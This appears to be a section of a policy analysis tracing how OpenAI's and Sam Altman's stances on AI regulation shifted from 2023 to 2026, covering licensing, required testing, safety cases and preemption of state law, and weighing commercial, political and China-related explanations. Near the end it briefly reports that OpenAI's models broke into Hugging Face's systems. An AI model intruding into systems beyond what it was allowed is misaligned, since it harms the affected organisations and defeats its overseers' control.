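Altman's statement on pacing the following week also concerned what companies would do themselves. On 12 September he backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier". Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that two days later Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or a law. He added that pacing did not mean stopping.

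OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Altman said that earlier company policies focused on the release of finished models and did not cover what happens during development. Writing safety cases before training is an improvement on testing only before release.

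Safety cases also came up at the 2023 hearing, where Gary Marcus, a scientist and AI critic who testified beside Altman, wanted developers to submit them to qualified outside reviewers to get a licence. A company's own safety case is a much weaker check if nobody outside the company can reject it.

### What disappeared and what came back

The table applies the four questions to each stage.

| | Is testing required? | Who tests? | Can the government refuse a release? | What happens to state law? |
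| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May and June 2023 | Yes, above a capability threshold | Developers and independent auditors, under a new agency | Yes, and it can withdraw a licence | No override requested |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | No | The US AI Safety Institute, by agreement | No | OpenAI opposes SB 1047, then asks for relief from state laws |
| May 2025 | No | The same institute, by agreement | No | One "light touch" federal approach |
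| June 2026 | Yes, once CAISI is ready | CAISI, with independent assessors for periodic checks | No | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier risks |
| September 2026 | Yes | As in June | No such power requested | OpenAI supports state bills until Congress acts |

After 2023, OpenAI's proposals no longer included a licence or a government power to refuse a release, and neither has returned. The proposals also dropped required testing and outside audits, but both returned in 2026, in more detail than Altman had given Kennedy. Altman in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026 both wanted strict rules to depend on a model's capabilities and to spare small developers.

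Saying that Altman reversed himself on regulation is fairly accurate for May 2025 but too simple for the whole period. By September 2026, he and OpenAI again supported much of what he had proposed in 2023, except for the part that would let the government overrule the company.

### Explanations for the change

Altman explained the change by saying he had learned more about how the world works. His best example was Europe, where a model had to go through a long process before release. He told Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri that OpenAI staff joked about announcing great new products that were "not available in the EU". Such delays could reasonably make a chief executive more wary of regulators. However, Altman already knew that approval takes time when he compared AI with drugs and aircraft in 2023. The European experience is a good reason to set a short deadline for licensing decisions,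 but it does less to explain why he stopped proposing licences at all.

Commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation. In 2023 Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company capped its investors' profits. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was planning to remove the cap and had announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. By June 2026 it was preparing to file for a stock market listing. A delayed release would now cost the company far more than it would have in 2023.

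A commercial motive could also explain the original proposal, because a licence is easier for an established company to obtain than for a new competitor. When Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey raised the concentration of the industry at the 2023 hearing, Altman replied that having few leading developers brought dangers but also benefits, since a small number would be easier to watch. He wanted to exempt startups and open-source developers, which makes it less likely that he proposed licensing purely to keep out competitors. Delays have since become more costly, which could have made licensing less attractive to OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

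Besides the licence, Marcus wanted in 2023 a safety review before widespread deployment, like the FDA's, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. He also warned that money would change OpenAI, saying that "missions drift". He reminded the senators that the company had promised to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman's position in 2025 fits that warning but does not prove that money was the cause.

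Schatz raised a similar concern in 2025, asking Altman in writing what would prevent "mission drift" under OpenAI's new corporate structure. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would keep control and that directors would have a legal duty to pursue the same mission. This arrangement may reassure people about who governs the company, but it does not let anyone outside OpenAI check a model or block its release.

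The September appeal drew similar criticism. Stanciuc argued that well-resourced developers could comply easily because they already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to do so. Lehane partly answered this in his post by proposing to limit the requirements to a handful of leading laboratories. He also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, since those laboratories now largely write their own rules. Both points are reasonable if Congress sets the threshold carefully, but they don't address the suspicion that OpenAI favours rules that would change little about how it operates. Stanciuc noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal that week by Florida's attorney general, which included a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state. A few days' silence is weak evidence for that suspicion,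 but the proposal was much closer to a licence than anything OpenAI endorsed.

The politics of AI regulation had changed as much as OpenAI's finances. In 2023 a Republican senator pressed Altman to accept a licence, and Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". By 2025 the chairman treated prior approval as a threat to the country, and Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

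The hearings give this some support, because Altman's strongest statements at both were replies to senators who had made clear what answer they wanted. But he raised licensing himself in 2023, before Graham asked about it. The political mood also cannot explain why he welcomed federal safety requirements on 14 September 2026, the same day Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

Competition with China explains some of the change in 2025. Altman told Cruz that American models were the best in the world but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". A licence that delayed American models by several months could use up much of that lead. But Graham had already raised China in 2023, and Altman had answered that controls needed to have global effect. At that time he saw America's strength in chips as a way to bring other countries into a system of controls. By 2025 he wanted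 the whole world to use American chips and services, and preferred "winning diffusion" to stopping it. That makes sense as a strategy for competing with China, but it largely abandons his earlier answer to the problem of unregulated foreign models.

The events of summer 2026 explain the urgency of the September appeal better than they explain why OpenAI returned to required testing. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the kind of incident that the duty to notify affected organisations would cover. Astra then showed how quickly capabilities were rising. Early in September Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models advanced. But OpenAI had already proposed mandatory evaluation in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. A more likely reason for that proposal is the hacking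 ability that Anthropic's Mythos showed in the spring, although the blueprint may also have been meant to head off an approval rule that the White House was reportedly considering.

None of this fully explains why OpenAI returned to supporting government testing but not licensing. In 2023 Altman said that much more powerful models would make a licence necessary, and by September 2026 OpenAI was describing such models as a reason for urgent laws. Its experience in June may have made OpenAI more afraid of government control, because officials had approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one under unpublished rules. But Anthropic had a worse experience that month and still wanted the government to be able to block models.
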